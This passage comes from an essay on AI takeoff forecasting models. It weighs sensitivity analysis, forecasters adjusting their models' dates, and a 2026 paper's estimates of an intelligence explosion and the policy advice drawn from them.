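Modellers can partly answer the charge by varying their inputs and publishing the results. Readers can then see which guesses to worry about, and researchers can see which to measure first. But this works only for inputs that the modeller knows are uncertain. Cotra let users change her assumptions, yet her model gave early dates too little weight. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she had used single fixed values for the time the price of computation takes to halve and for the rate of software progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, a formal analysis using ranges for both would probably have shown that they were crucial.

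The result can also depend on choices that aren't listed as parameters. Davidson estimates a 25% chance of a takeoff under one year when he counts cognitive tasks across the whole economy, but only 10% when he counts just the tasks in AI research. That change of definition makes as much difference as lowering the computation needed for AGI by a factor of 100,000.

Another hidden choice in the AI Futures Model helps link early automation of coding to a fast takeoff. The forecasters set the simulation to draw correlated values for how fast AI improves at coding and at research taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early automation and fast takeoff belong together. He suggests that if AGI takes longer to arrive, developers will have built up so much computing power by then that takeoff could be extremely fast. Varying the inputs without also varying their correlation wouldn't reveal this problem.

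Sensitivity analysis does little to answer the charge that modellers choose their conclusion when they choose their equations. Testing that charge requires trying different equations on the same data. titotal did this with METR's time horizons and got a wider range of possible futures. Such comparisons make it harder to be overconfident, but they can't show which equation is right until the equations make measurably different predictions.

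### When forecasters overrule their models

Both of the AI Futures Project's main forecasters treat their model's output as only one consideration. When Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to 2032, he also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His experience with the *AI 2027* model justified this, because he had replaced its date for the superhuman coder, December 2028, with 2030 and later thought 2030 looked better.

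Kokotajlo mostly did the opposite. In December 2025, his intuition was that AI would automate all coding within five years, but he moved his forecast later because of the model. He suspected his intuition was wrong but still gave it some weight because it had served him well over the previous decade.

These adjustments weaken the claim that a model makes a forecast transparent, since the last step is still a personal judgment. But adjusting the result openly is more honest than quietly changing the inputs. So many inputs are guesses that a forecaster who disliked a result could change a few to get the one he wanted, and readers would mistake his intuition for a calculation. Lifland publishes the model's date beside his own, so readers can see how much he changed and why. Kokotajlo's case also shows that the model isn't merely a way to justify what its builders already believed.

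Some defenders of *AI 2027* claim only that its model can check whether a view formed by other means contradicts reasonable assumptions about growth. A model can be useful for this even if its dates are unreliable, but passing the check is weak evidence for a view, because many incompatible forecasts would also pass.

### Using the models to advise governments

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan and colleagues use both methods to advise governments. They extend METR's trend to estimate that in mid-2028 AI will become able to do research projects that take people months. They then use Jones's equation to estimate what would happen if AI took over all AI research.

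The central estimates of $r$, from three fields of AI research, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1, at which the loop slows down. The forecast of a tenfold acceleration assumes that $r$ stays near the central estimates and that nothing else slows progress.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (word fragments) a day. In tests on AI research problems, models used about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's AI.

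Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these calculations. Growth in computing power may have inflated past estimates of $r$, but most of those estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low. They still conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should urgently prepare for one. Davidson and Eth co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent endorsement of their models.

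Much of the advice would make sense even if the central estimates were wrong. The paper recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report the kinds of figures that Cunningham and colleagues want published. These figures would help economists estimate $r$ and would be useful whether it turned out to be 0.8 or 1.8. Emergency plans and better defences against biological attacks would also be useful even if AI progress never accelerated.

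Other proposals would do far more harm if the models were wrong. Governments might limit how much AI's capabilities can increase within a given period, or arrange with data centres to pause particular research projects. Delays would postpone AI's benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured. They suggest preparing such measures in advance and using them as evidence emerges. That requires recognising the start of an intelligence explosion, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet found a precise way to define it.
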